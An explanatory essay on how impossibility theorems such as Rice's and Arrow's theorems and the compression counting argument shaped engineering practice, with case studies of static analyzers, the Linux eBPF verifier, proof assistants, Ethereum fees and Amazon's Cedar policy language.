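# What Impossibility Theorems Have Changed in Engineering Practice

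## What an impossibility theorem says, and what counts as a change in practice

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method can satisfy all of a stated list of demands. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no program can correctly answer, for every program it inspects, a yes-or-no question about what that program does when it runs, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Arrow's theorem, from 1951, shows that no voting procedure for combining rankings of three or more options into one meets a short list of conditions that each look reasonable alone. Newer theorems limit how fairly a risk score can treat two groups of people at once, and how well a learning algorithm can perform when it assumes nothing about its data. People kept writing program checkers and holding elections after these proofs appeared, and only historical evidence can show whether the proofs changed how they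 did so.

Physicists call impossibility theorems no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of one branch of the field, defines a no-go theorem as a formal argument that certain assumptions cannot all hold alongside a theory's predictions, so at least one must be given up. The demands and assumptions from which a theorem follows are its premises, and the theorem rules out only the whole combination. An engineer can therefore avoid the impossibility by giving up any one premise that the proof needs.

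*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023), a paper in the philosophy of physics, compares a theorem's premises to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one setting fails to open the lock, which leaves the other settings to try. The paper's example is a US Forest Service team that had to plan land use in part of the Shoshone National Forest in the mid-1990s, ahead of a proposed oil and gas lease. The team had to involve the oil company, local industries and government units, who disagreed about the plans. Arrow's theorem seemed to rule out a fair way of combining their rankings. The agency carried on with joint planning anyway, and its plans became easier to sustain. One reason was that the theorem's premises did not fit the case well. Arrow's theorem allows people to rank the alternatives in any order, but the legally required environmental review put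 them in a natural order. Another reason was that the agency needed only a plan that people would not challenge, and a process they saw as fair and transparent could deliver one. Nothing in the account suggests that the planners had Arrow's theorem in mind, so the case shows a way around the theorem but not that the theorem led anyone to it.

Some premises are easier to give up than others. Freeborn and colleagues contrast Arrow's premises with those of Bell's theorem in quantum physics, since most commentators treat Bell's premises as untouchable. An engineer is in much the same position when a law or contract fixes one of the premises.

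### A small example: compressing files

A lossless compressor turns a file into a shorter one from which a matching decompressor can rebuild the original exactly. No such program can shorten every file, and counting is enough to prove it. Might's *Impossibly good compression* works through the case of three-bit files. There are eight of them but only four two-bit files, so if all eight are compressed to two bits, at least two must become the same file, and the decompressor cannot restore both. Allowing one-bit and empty files raises the number of shorter files to seven, which is still one too few. The same holds at every length, because there are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones.

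The shortfall grows from one file to nearly all of them when the compressor has to save a useful amount. Of all the files of exactly 1,000 bits, a compressor can shorten fewer than 1 in 512 by ten bits or more, because the results must have 990 bits or fewer and there are only 2⁹⁹¹ − 1 files of that size. If the saving has to be 100 bits, a tenth of the file, the share falls below 1 in 2⁹⁹, a number with 30 digits.

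Any lossless compressor that shortens some file must lengthen another. Suppose it lengthened none, and take the shortest file that it shortens, from n bits to m. Every m-bit file keeps its length, so those files already use every possible m-bit output, and none is left for the n-bit file.

Yet compression works on the files people keep, because they are nothing like a random draw from all possible files. Deutsch (1996), in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3*, reports that English text usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3 in DEFLATE, the format that gzip uses. For zlib, a software library for the format, *Technical Details* gives typical ratios of 2:1 to 5:1 and describes a 50-megabyte file of zeros that shrank to about 49 kilobytes. DEFLATE replaces a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier occurrence, up to 32 kilobytes back, and gives shorter codes to more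 common symbols. A file of random bits has very little repetition or difference in symbol frequency for a compressor to use.

Each block in the format starts with a short header that states its type, and one type is uncompressed data. A block that compression would enlarge can therefore be stored as it is, with only a few extra bytes. Deutsch puts the worst case at 5 bytes for every 32-kilobyte block, or 0.015% for large files. With zlib's default settings, the worst case is 5 bytes per 16 kilobytes, about 0.03%, plus six bytes for the whole stream. The percentage is much higher for tiny files, and a single byte becomes twelve.

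The premises in this case are that the compressor accepts every file, always produces a shorter one, and allows exact recovery, and that the decompressor receives only the compressed bits. DEFLATE drops the requirement that the output always be shorter, while formats for photographs and music often drop exact recovery instead. People overlook the premise about what the decompressor receives. A program that stores part of the data in the file's name seems to contradict the theorem, but only because nobody counted the bits in the name.

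### Four questions to ask of any such theorem

An impossibility theorem applies to a system only if its premises are true of that system. For compression, the doubtful premise is that the method must handle every file, since no user has every file. A domain restriction limits the inputs a method must handle so that the theorem no longer applies. To work, it has to exclude inputs that the proof depends on. Promoters of miraculous compressors, according to Might, concede that their programs fail below some minimum size, often 1,024 bits, and believe that this gets them past the proof. But the proof doesn't depend on small files, and it applies just as well to files one bit longer than the minimum.

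It also matters whether the demand is exact or approximate. Replacing an exact demand with an approximate one is a relaxation, and a small relaxation is often enough to avoid the impossibility. Someone who accepts a slightly altered photograph, for example, can have a much smaller file. But even a large relaxation can fail. Suppose a customer no longer asks the program to shorten every file, and asks only that it shorten one in a hundred 1,000-bit files by at least ten bits without loss. This is still impossible, because at most 1 in 512 can be shortened that much. A theorem that only rules out perfection leaves open how close a method can come, and finding out requires calculating the bound.

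A worst-case claim is that every method fails on some input, which leaves open how often it fails. The basic compression theorem is of this type. The count for 1,000-bit files is much stronger because it covers nearly all of them, but it is still a poor guide to what happens on an ordinary computer. People who argue from impossibility theorems easily confuse "most possible inputs" with "most inputs that anyone will supply". Encrypted files and already compressed files are common, and a compressor can do little with either, so it is also a mistake to assume that hard inputs don't occur in practice.

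Finally, some proofs rest on an assumption that nobody has proved. The file-counting proof does not, but many results in computer science are conditional. They hold only if, for example, P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. An engineer who designs around a conditional result is also relying on the conjecture, which could turn out to be false.

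### What Nancy Lynch thought they were good for

The most direct discussion of how impossibility theorems affect people who build systems is a 1989 talk by Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist at MIT. Her field, distributed computing, studies machines that work together by sharing memory or exchanging messages. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) counted more than 100 such proofs and traced them all to a single limitation. A machine can act only on the information that reaches it, so if it receives the same information in two situations, it will behave the same way in both, even if it should behave differently.

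Lynch admitted that these results look useless at first, since they don't enable computers to do anything new. She answered that they show people when to stop trying to devise or improve an algorithm, but she doubted that many developers do stop. She thought most keep trying even when someone shows them a proof that their goal is unreachable. She did not attribute this to obstinacy, since developers have some flexibility in their goals. A developer who cannot have a guarantee may settle for a system that works with "sufficiently high probability", and the theorem might then lead them to state more carefully what the system accomplishes. Lynch qualified this account with "probably" and "might" and named no systems, so it is a well-placed observer's impression rather than survey evidence.

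The other benefits on her list went mainly to researchers. Impossibility proofs sometimes prompted them to look for ways around a limit, such as algorithms that make random choices. The formal models they developed for the proofs were also useful for specifying and verifying software. To write a proof, they also had to state exactly what they were assuming, which ordinary design work seldom requires.

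One of Lynch's own results shows why it matters to write a theorem's conditions down. With Mansour and Fekete, she studied how to deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets. Each packet carries a header, which helps the receiver tell a new message from an old packet that arrives late. They proved that no protocol can do this with finitely many headers and a limit on how many packets it needs per message when all goes well. The channel can hold some packets back and release them later, and the receiver will mistake them for a new message. People who worked on practical protocols found the result natural, almost folk wisdom. Lynch doubted that a network designer would have noticed the condition about packets per message, and at first she, Mansour and Fekete did not think it was necessary either. Then Attiya, Fischer, Wang and Zuck found an exception to the folk wisdom, a protocol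 that uses finitely many headers and violates only that condition. It is hopeless in practice, because it sends more and more packets as time goes on and the network gets slower and slower.

Lynch's remark about claims has some later support. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (Lynch, 2025) reprints the citation for a prize she shared for proving that machines cannot guarantee agreement when messages may take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash. Jennifer Welch and Nir Shavit wrote in the citation that the result led system designers to clarify the circumstances in which their systems work. A prize citation is not a neutral source, and this one gives no examples, but it describes the same effect Lynch described in 1989.

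### Three kinds of effect, and how to tell what caused them

Looking only for new inventions would miss what Lynch described, so it helps to separate three effects. In a design change, people build a system, rule or tool differently because of a theorem. In a change of claims, the system stays the same, but its makers narrow their promises or state a choice they had left unstated. In use as justification, people cite a theorem to support something they were already doing. For example, a vendor whose compressor has always handled spreadsheets badly might answer complaints by pointing out that no program can compress everything. The theorem is true, but it doesn't explain why the compressor handles spreadsheets badly.

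A change of claims, like a design change, may have practical consequences. Because zlib is documented as sometimes producing output larger than its input, it also supplies functions that calculate the largest possible output, which a programmer can use to reserve enough memory in advance.

The best evidence that a theorem changed practice is a statement by the designers, preferably made at the time, that they chose one thing because they knew another was impossible. A theorist's later account is weaker evidence. Standards and laws that name the theorem are good evidence that the drafters knew of it, though they may have cited it only to explain a decision they had made on other grounds. Timing can rule out a cause more easily than it can establish one. If a practice begins soon after a theorem appears, among people who had read it, that suggests the theorem had an influence. But we also need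 to check whether the practice already existed, perhaps under another name, because engineers often run into a limit long before anyone proves it. For example, the protocol designers who recognized Lynch's result as folk wisdom already believed it before they saw her proof, so the proof may have sharpened their understanding but cannot have been the source of their belief.

DEFLATE gives a mixed result on these tests. Deutsch mentions the counting argument by name in the specification and states the bound on expansion in the next sentence, which is fairly strong evidence that the theorem shaped what he was willing to promise. The evidence that it shaped the design is weaker. He does not say why the format includes uncompressed blocks, and an engineer who had never heard of the counting argument would probably have seen a simple compressor enlarge an already compressed file, which is reason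 enough to include them.

These tests probably miss one effect almost entirely. If Lynch was right that impossibility results sometimes persuade people to stop, then some of their influence is on projects that nobody started, which rarely leave a document behind. The tests are just as likely to overstate the influence of theorems, because much of the testimony about what theorems achieved comes from the people who proved them and their colleagues.

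## Rice's theorem and the tools that look for bugs in programs

Rice's theorem applies most directly to static analyzers, programs that inspect the code of other programs for bugs without running it. Several teams that built these tools have published frank accounts of their choices, and most had no theorem of their own to promote. The evidence about why engineers made their choices is therefore better here than for most impossibility results.

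### What the theorem rules out

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it correctly in every case. If a perfect halting checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "never halts". The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

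Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to other questions about behavior. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program has a certain property, such as printing the word "error" on at least one input. Let B be a program that has this property. To learn whether a program A halts on a certain input, one could write a program T that runs A on that input, discards anything A prints, and then does whatever B does. If A halts, T behaves exactly like B and has the property. If A never halts, T runs forever and prints nothing, so it lacks the property. Checking T would therefore reveal whether A halts, which Turing proved no program can always determine. The same argument works for any other property of behavior that some programs have and others lack, except that if a program that runs forever and prints nothing has the property, B must be a program that lacks it.

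*Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (Horváth, Kovács and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to whether a variable keeps one value throughout a run, which matters for compilers. Its example sets x to 5 and changes it to 6 only if some other program finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether x stays constant could also solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem concerns the results a program produces, so it doesn't apply to questions about the program's text, such as whether every "if" has braces after it. A checker can also find out whether a program finishes within a thousand steps by running it and counting. The theorem is a worst-case claim, so the program that a given checker fails on may be one that nobody would write.

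Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Consider a program that takes no further input and has one kilobyte of memory, including the memory that records its place in the code. It has at most 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so a checker could in principle run it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would prove that it loops forever. But that number has 2,467 digits, and for a large program the limit on memory is no practical help to a checker.

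The last premise is that the checker must give a correct yes or no every time. A tool can catch every bug by warning about every line, or avoid false alarms by never warning. Rice's theorem rules out only a tool that does both on every program. When a tool raises a false alarm on a program that someone has shown to be safe, its makers can fix that case, though the theorem implies that there is always another.

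### Sound analysis and the Airbus programs

A sound analysis never misses an error of the kind it looks for, but it can raise false alarms. It over-approximates, meaning it considers everything the program could do along with some things it could not. Suppose a program divides by x − x + 1, with x between 0 and 10. The divisor is always 1. A tool that records only a range for each variable computes [0, 10] − [0, 10] = [−10, 10], because the smallest difference between two numbers in that range is 0 − 10 and the largest is 10 − 0. Adding 1 gives [−9, 11]. This range contains 0, so the tool warns of a division by zero that can never happen. The ranges do not record that both occurrences of x have the same value.

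Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory of such methods in 1977 and called it abstract interpretation. The analyzer executes the program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Its designer chooses the type of description, called an abstract domain, and gives a rule for how each instruction changes a description. Each rule must cover every value that could occur. Where two branches of the program meet, the analyzer merges their descriptions. For example, the intervals [0, 3] and [8, 9] become [0, 9], which includes 5 even though no run produces it.

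Loops need special treatment because the analysis might never end. If a counter starts at 0 and grows by one each time, its range becomes [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on. After a few rounds the analyzer jumps to a much looser range, such as every number from 0 up, which is called widening. It then tightens that range if it can. When the analysis finishes, its descriptions cover every possible run, so if none of them includes an error, no run contains one.

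Richer descriptions produce fewer false alarms but take longer to compute. The octagon domain, for example, also tracks sums and differences of pairs of variables. If a program copies x into y and then divides by x − y + 1, the octagon domain records that x − y is 0. The divisor is therefore 1, and the analyzer no longer warns of a possible division by zero.

The best-known sound analyzer is probably Astrée, which a group including the Cousots began in Paris in November 2001. It looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as division by zero, numbers too large for the machine to store, and reading past the end of an array. According to École Normale Supérieure's project website, *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 contained no such errors. The analysis of the 132,000-line program took 80 minutes on a PC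 and produced no false alarms. General-purpose analyzers usually raise false alarms on 10 to 20% of a program's basic operations, according to the same page. Even a rate of 1% would leave engineers with 1,000 false alarms to check in a program with 100,000 operations.

Astrée can be sound and raise no false alarms without contradicting Rice's theorem because it achieves this only on certain programs. It does not accept recursion, in which a function calls itself, or dynamic memory allocation, in which a program requests more memory as it runs. Embedded software rarely uses either. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs*, a 2012 paper on a successor tool, describes how Astrée's developers also tailored it to its customer by adding and refining domains until no false alarms remained on a family of Airbus programs of up to a million lines. One domain handles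 digital filters, the formulas that smooth sensor signals, because it is hard to show with ordinary ranges that a filter's output stays within bounds.

The users had to work for this precision too. In *Astrée*, the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris describe analyzing a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took around six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Airbus wanted a proof, so the engineers had to investigate every alarm. They traced many of them to one piece of code that the program used repeatedly. Astrée was widening too often there, which in one use of the code stretched a range about 200-fold. The engineers extracted a small example, and Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often. This reduced the total to 327 alarms, and the engineers moved on to the next cause.

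### Tools that miss bugs on purpose

Most programmers would not put up with 467 alarms, and most companies have no team of researchers to call. In 2002, a company called Coverity began selling a bug-finder that came from a university research project. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) explains that the product, unlike Astrée, tried to find as many errors as it could rather than prove that there were none. It skipped code that caused too many false alarms or was too hard to analyze, sometimes whole files. By December 2009 it had about 700 customers.

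Their account is mostly about people. When more than 30% of the warnings were false, users began to ignore the tool and dismiss true warnings as well, so Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its established checks. Users also labeled a warning false if they didn't understand it. For many years Coverity therefore dropped its checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time. It could find these errors without too much difficulty but had trouble explaining them to many users. Most customers ran the tool overnight and wanted it to finish within 12 hours, so it had to check about 1,400 lines a minute, or a million lines a night. A permanent team of some of Coverity's best engineers worked only on getting the tool to read the nonstandard versions of C that customers' compilers accepted.

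Google learned similar lessons from FindBugs, an analyzer for Java. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that the company first ran it every night and listed the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

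Google's later system, Tricorder, shows warnings while a colleague reviews a proposed change to the code. The Tricorder team counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action on it, whether or not the warning is correct. If readers mark more than 10% of an analyzer's warnings as not useful, the team switches the analyzer off until its authors improve it. Sadowski and colleagues say in a footnote that one of them first chose the 10% figure "somewhat arbitrarily". One check drew roughly one complaint a week, although its warnings were always correct. The complaints stopped after the team reworded the message.

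Accurate warnings are not enough to get bugs fixed, and the clearest evidence comes from Facebook. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes how the team behind the company's analyzer, Infer, first ran it nightly on the Android code and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to suitable developers. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, yet the developers fixed almost none. When the team had Infer comment on each code change during review instead, the fix rate rose above 70%, though the analysis and its false-positive rate had not changed. Developers explained that a nightly report interrupted other work and often concerned code they no longer dealt with, whereas a review comment arrived while they were thinking about the code in question. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial, and the newly introduced bugs may have been easier to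 fix than the old ones, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large jump.

### What an unsound tool can promise

By 2015, missing some bugs on purpose was normal practice, but published papers often mentioned it only in passing. In a manifesto published that year, *In Defense of Soundiness*, a group of researchers asked their colleagues to be more open about it. They knew of no realistic tool for analyzing whole programs that did not deliberately make unsound choices. If Astrée is an exception, it is because it accepts only part of C.

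"In Defense of Soundiness: A Manifesto" uses the word "soundy" for an analysis that treats most of a language soundly but ignores a few features that experts know to be troublesome. One such feature is JavaScript's eval, which runs a piece of text as code. An analyzer that cannot work out the text in advance can treat eval as if it might do anything, which floods the results with impossible behavior, or as if it does nothing. Practical tools often do the latter. Nearly every large JavaScript program uses eval, so a claim of soundness "except for eval" may mean very little. The manifesto calls for papers to name such omissions and measure their effects, which would change the claims made about the tools but not the tools themselves.

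A team connected with Facebook went further and found a guarantee for an unsound tool. RacerD, a part of Infer, looks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. Its developers had planned to prove programs free of races, but they gave that up when the company's Android engineers, who were about to let parts of the app run in parallel, needed help sooner. Programmers fixed more than 2,500 of the races it reported in the year to March 2018. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) recounts two later attempts to make RacerD miss fewer races. Both caused too many false alarms for Facebook to use them.

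They then asked whether a different theorem might explain why RacerD worked so well, and proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealized version of it never reports a false race. They assume that a program may take either branch at every "if" and that it contains no recursion. The first assumption suits most of Facebook's Android code, where the use of a lock seldom depends on a condition. A tool could avoid false alarms by finding nothing, so they also built a version close to the idealized one and compared it with RacerD on real projects. It reported 10 to 57% fewer races, but they argue that it would still have found thousands of bugs. Although the theorem did not hold for RacerD itself, RacerD's developers adopted it as a guide for later changes, so a theorem about what is possible did influence the tool's design.

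### How much of this was due to Rice's theorem

Astrée provides the strongest evidence for the theorem's influence. Its developers write that program verification is undecidable and that, "faced with this mathematical impossibility", they chose a tool that reports every possible error and occasionally a false one. They credit Church, Gödel and Turing, not Rice, but the limit is the same. This is a firsthand account, but they wrote it after the tool had succeeded, and theorists would naturally describe their work this way.

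Undecidability explains why a tool must sometimes be wrong, but not which mistakes it should make. In *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems*, Horváth, Kovács and Porkoláb (2024) write about the Clang Static Analyzer, a widely available bug-finder for C and related languages. They cite Rice's theorem to explain why analyzers approximate, but they say bug-finders are designed to favor missed errors over false alarms because developers lose trust in a tool that overwhelms them. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues likewise treat undecidability as the source of a trade-off, which they approach by weighing the harm from missed bugs, the computing required and the user's time. They expected unsound tools to come first in almost every field, and sound ones to follow where soundness was easy to achieve or a single missed bug could be catastrophic.

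Rice's theorem applies equally to two of Facebook's tools, Infer and Zoncolan. But Facebook tolerates more false alarms from Zoncolan, which looks for security and privacy flaws, because an attacker might exploit a flaw that it misses. When Zoncolan cannot tell which function a piece of code will call, it considers all the candidates. Security specialists sort through the full list of alarms, and other developers see only a selection.

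Running time alone would probably have forced most of these compromises. If Rice's theorem were false and a perfect checker existed but took a century per program, Coverity would still have needed a faster, imperfect one, because its customers wanted results by morning. Real computers are already in roughly this position. Their memory is finite, so the questions are decidable in principle, but analyzers for large programs still approximate. Bessey and colleagues explain Coverity's choices at length without appealing to undecidability. Google put off deeper analysis because it took more resources and produced false alarms, and because plenty of simple checks remained to be written. Some of those checks concern only a program's text, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A rule about braces would have caught "goto fail", a 2014 bug that made software accept invalid security certificates.

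So the theorem led to a documented design change in Astrée, but had at most a background role in the commercial tools. It may have kept their makers from attempting a perfect checker, which is the effect Lynch thought impossibility proofs should have, but the makers do not say so.

### Cohen's virus proof

Antivirus software has its own version of the theorem. In 1987, Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist who had run some of the first experiments with computer viruses, published a proof that no program can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. His argument resembles Turing's. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the detector calls it harmless, and does nothing if the detector calls it a virus, so either answer would be wrong.

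Antivirus companies sold detectors despite Cohen's proof. Their early products searched files for signatures, short sequences of bytes taken from known viruses. Whether a file contains a signature is a question about its text, so the proof does not apply, but a signature scanner cannot recognize a new virus. When virus writers began to disguise each copy by encrypting it differently, the companies added emulators, which run a suspicious file for a limited time inside a simulated computer. They also added rules that flag suspicious features, and had to keep false alarms rare because a product that deleted legitimate software, such as an accounting program, would lose customers.

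Cohen's proof was probably not the reason for any of this. A company with a sample of a virus could think of searching for its bytes without a theorem, and emulators needed time limits anyway because customers were waiting for their files to open. Security writers have mostly used the result to justify why no product catches everything. Cohen himself worked on checksums, which reveal when a program file has changed without any analysis of what the file would do. His self-referring virus does have a practical counterpart, since malware writers test their programs against popular antivirus products and alter them until they are not detected.

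### AI models as bug-finders

By 2026 AI models were finding serious flaws in widely used software, including some that years of testing and static analysis had missed, and the strongest models could write working attacks. Rice's theorem applies to them as it does to Coverity, because a model running on a computer is a program. A model that finds nothing wrong in some code has not proved that the code is safe. Models can, however, help write proofs about particular programs, which a separate program then checks.

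The handling of false alarms has changed most. An AI agent that flags a possible bug can build the program and run it on the input that should make it crash. A crash confirms the report. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because one run is enough to show that an error occurs, while showing that it never occurs requires accounting for every run. If the program doesn't crash, the bug may still exist, and some flaws, such as a data race that depends on rare timing, are hard to confirm this way.

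Models can now produce confirmed bug reports faster than many maintainers can fix the bugs, and a hurried fix may break something else. Facebook's developers ignored Infer's nightly reports even though most were correct, so better accuracy alone is unlikely to get the bugs fixed.

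## Languages and coding rules made simple enough to check

Rice's theorem applies to checkers that must handle every possible program. The teams behind Coverity and Infer kept that requirement and let their tools make mistakes. Other engineers changed what the checker receives, either by banning programs that are hard to analyze, including some correct ones, or by requiring programmers to supply evidence that their programs are safe. The checker can then reject any program it cannot verify, and the programmer has to rewrite the program until the checker can verify it.

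### How Linux checks eBPF programs

Since December 2014, a Linux system called eBPF has let users load small programs into the running kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A bug in the kernel can crash the whole machine, so a static analyzer called the verifier inspects each program first, and the kernel refuses any that the verifier cannot show to be safe. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, a safe program must, among other things, finish within a reasonable time and never read memory it has no right to.

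*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the verifier checks a program. The verifier maps the routes through the program, then follows each one instruction by instruction, tracking the range of values each number could have. If a number lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds 20, the verifier follows one route with the range 21 to 30 and another with 10 to 20. For each pointer, it records which block of memory the pointer refers to and how far into the block it may reach. It rejects the program if any access might fall outside the block. A program that reads a network packet must therefore first compare the position it will read with the packet's end. Without that comparison, the verifier rejects the program even if every packet that arrives is long enough.

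The verifier also stops and rejects the program once it has inspected a million instructions across all routes. It goes through a loop one round at a time, so a loop of 20 instructions that runs 100 times uses about 2,000 of the million. Branches inside a loop raise the count much faster. With one two-way branch per round, 20 rounds produce 2²⁰ routes, which is more than a million. The verifier avoids some of this work by abandoning a route when it reaches a point with values that an earlier, safe route has covered.

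The rules used to be much stricter. Until 2019, a program could have at most 4,096 instructions, and the verifier rejected every loop. Corbet (2018), in *Bounded loops in BPF programs*, explained that a program that never ends would let an attacker tie up the machine, but called the ban heavy-handed because it excluded many useful programs. Programmers got around it by having the compiler repeat the loop's body once for each iteration. A kernel document, *bpf design QA*, said it was "not clear yet" whether eBPF could support loops safely.

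Fastabend (2018), in *Add initial support to allow bounded loops*, proposed finding each loop's counter and using it to prove that the loop ends. In 2019, Starovoitov introduced a cruder method, in which the verifier simulates every round. Linux raised the size limit to a million instructions at about the same time, though qmonnet (2023), in *Did you know?*, notes that the old limit still applies to users without special privileges. *Loops and Iterators in eBPF*, by ebpfchirp, explains a later addition that runs a loop for the program, up to about 8 million times, without using up the instruction budget. The company Isovalent has demonstrated, in *eBPF: yes, it's Turing complete*, that eBPF can carry out any computation, although each piece of code still has to pass the verifier.

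Simulating every round of a loop is still a lot of work for the verifier. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) proposed a form of widening. For a counter that runs from 0 to 999, the verifier would assume the whole range at once and finish in two visits instead of 1,000. In a trial on about 6,700 programs, 382 needed more than 10,000 inspected instructions, and the change cut the work by over half for 89 of those. But 38 programs that used to pass now failed.

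### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes a record of n bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer, then a second record of at most 800 − n bytes directly after it. The second record cannot run past the end, because n + (800 − n) = 800. But the verifier keeps a separate range for each value. It places the second record's start and length each in [0, 800], adds them to get [0, 1600], and rejects the program. Range-based analyzers raise a false alarm about x − x + 1 for the same reason, but a programmer can ignore a false alarm, unlike a rejection.

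In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 72 changes that programmers made to three eBPF projects because the verifier had rejected safe code. In 27 cases, the programmers broke up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. In 22, they rewrote source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could analyze. The developers of a data cache had to write seven programs instead of two. Jia and colleagues searched for such changes, so their figures don't show how often the verifier rejects safe code.

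Compiler settings can determine whether the verifier accepts a program. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) includes a correct two-line program that the verifier rejects when the programmer turns optimization off. The verifier also sometimes rejects safe programs because it follows a path that no run could take. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes a quick extra test that led the verifier to accept all five of the safe programs tried.

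Rice's theorem does not force any of these rejections, because a program that must stop within a fixed number of steps has only finitely many possible runs. But exact answers would take too long to compute inside a kernel.

eBPF Docs gives security and speed as reasons for the design. Programs run with the kernel's full powers, and a program that has passed verification needs no expensive checks while it runs. The docs do not mention undecidability, but readers of the news site LWN argued about the halting problem when Linux began to allow loops in these programs. One of them, Karellen (2019), pointed out in *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel* that a verifier can simply declare any program it cannot classify "not verified". This describes the design well, though Karellen was not involved in creating it.

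### Loop rules, types, fees and policies

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft, has a similar rule for programmers. Gerard Holzmann, who worked there, published ten rules for safety-critical code in 2006. One requires every loop to have a fixed upper bound that a tool can easily prove. If the tool can't prove the bound, the code breaks the rule, even if the loop always ends. Code that goes through a list of unknown length therefore needs a counter that stops it after a set number of items. Holzmann argued that bounding loops and banning recursion together prevent runaway code. He wanted rules that tools could check mechanically, but he did not justify this one by undecidability.

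Type checkers are so familiar that few programmers think of them as restrictions. They reject a program that might, for example, multiply a number by a word. A typical type checker rejects the program even if the faulty line is in a branch that never runs, because it doesn't try to work out which branches run. Robin Milner, who introduced ML's type system in 1978, called his aim largely practical. He wanted programmers to be able to write one procedure for many kinds of data and still have the compiler rule out type errors. Textbooks now often cite undecidability to explain why type checkers reject some programs that would run without type errors, but Milner did not give it as his motive.

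Rocq, formerly Coq, is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs people write in it. It accepts a recursive function only if each recursive call works on a smaller piece of the original input. The usual definition of quicksort fails this test because it calls itself on newly built lists, so the programmer must also prove that those lists are shorter. According to Rocq's manual, the rule is meant to ensure that functions terminate. This matters because a proof in Rocq is itself a program, and a function that called itself forever could pass for a proof of any false statement.

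Any language that guarantees termination must leave out some functions that a terminating program could compute, however its rules are designed. Suppose every program in some language terminates, and the programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A program in an ordinary language can take a number n, run program n on the input n, and add one to the result. This new program always terminates, but for every n its result on the input n differs from program n's, so no program on the list computes the same function.

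Ethereum, a blockchain on which thousands of computers run the same programs, instead guarantees termination by capping fees. Each step of a program costs a fee in a unit called gas, and the sender sets the maximum in advance. If the gas runs out, the computers stop, undo the program's effects and keep the fee. In Ethereum's white paper, Vitalik Buterin explicitly links the danger of infinite loops to the halting problem and presents the cap as the solution. Gavin Wood writes in the technical specification that fees "sidestep the inevitable questions stemming from Turing completeness". Jia and colleagues apply a similar idea to kernel programs in their system Rex, which replaces the verifier with the safety rules of the language Rust and a timer that stops programs that run too long.

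Amazon's Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what in an application, such as which employees may open a file. Along with speed and readability, its designers' main goals included analysis by a tool that could always determine whether two sets of rules allow exactly the same requests. Guaranteeing that every program terminates is not enough to make such analysis possible. A program that runs another program for n steps and reports whether it has finished will terminate for every n, but a method for deciding whether it ever reports "yes" would solve the halting problem. Cedar therefore has no loops or recursion and only a small set of operations, which lets the tool translate any set of well-typed rules into a formula that a solver can decide.

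Of these cases, Ethereum has the most explicit statement from the time of the design connecting it with undecidability. But Ethereum would have needed fees anyway, because a program that halts only after a century would still block the network. The same objection applies to eBPF and the JPL rule. Cedar is a more convincing example, because its designers wanted a correct yes or no every time, which Rice's theorem rules out for a general-purpose language. Speed was another reason to keep Cedar simple, since an application has to wait for its decision on each request. Even so, Cedar and Ethereum are the clearest examples of design changes connected with undecidability, clearer than any in the history of commercial bug-finders.

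### Making the author supply the proof

A checker can accept more programs if someone else proves them safe. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe and the receiving computer only checks the proof. They used it early on for packet filters that run inside a kernel.

Checking a formal proof is easy because each step must follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules. The checker reads through the proof once and tests each step. Finding a proof is harder because there are many possible steps at every point, and most of them don't lead to a proof.

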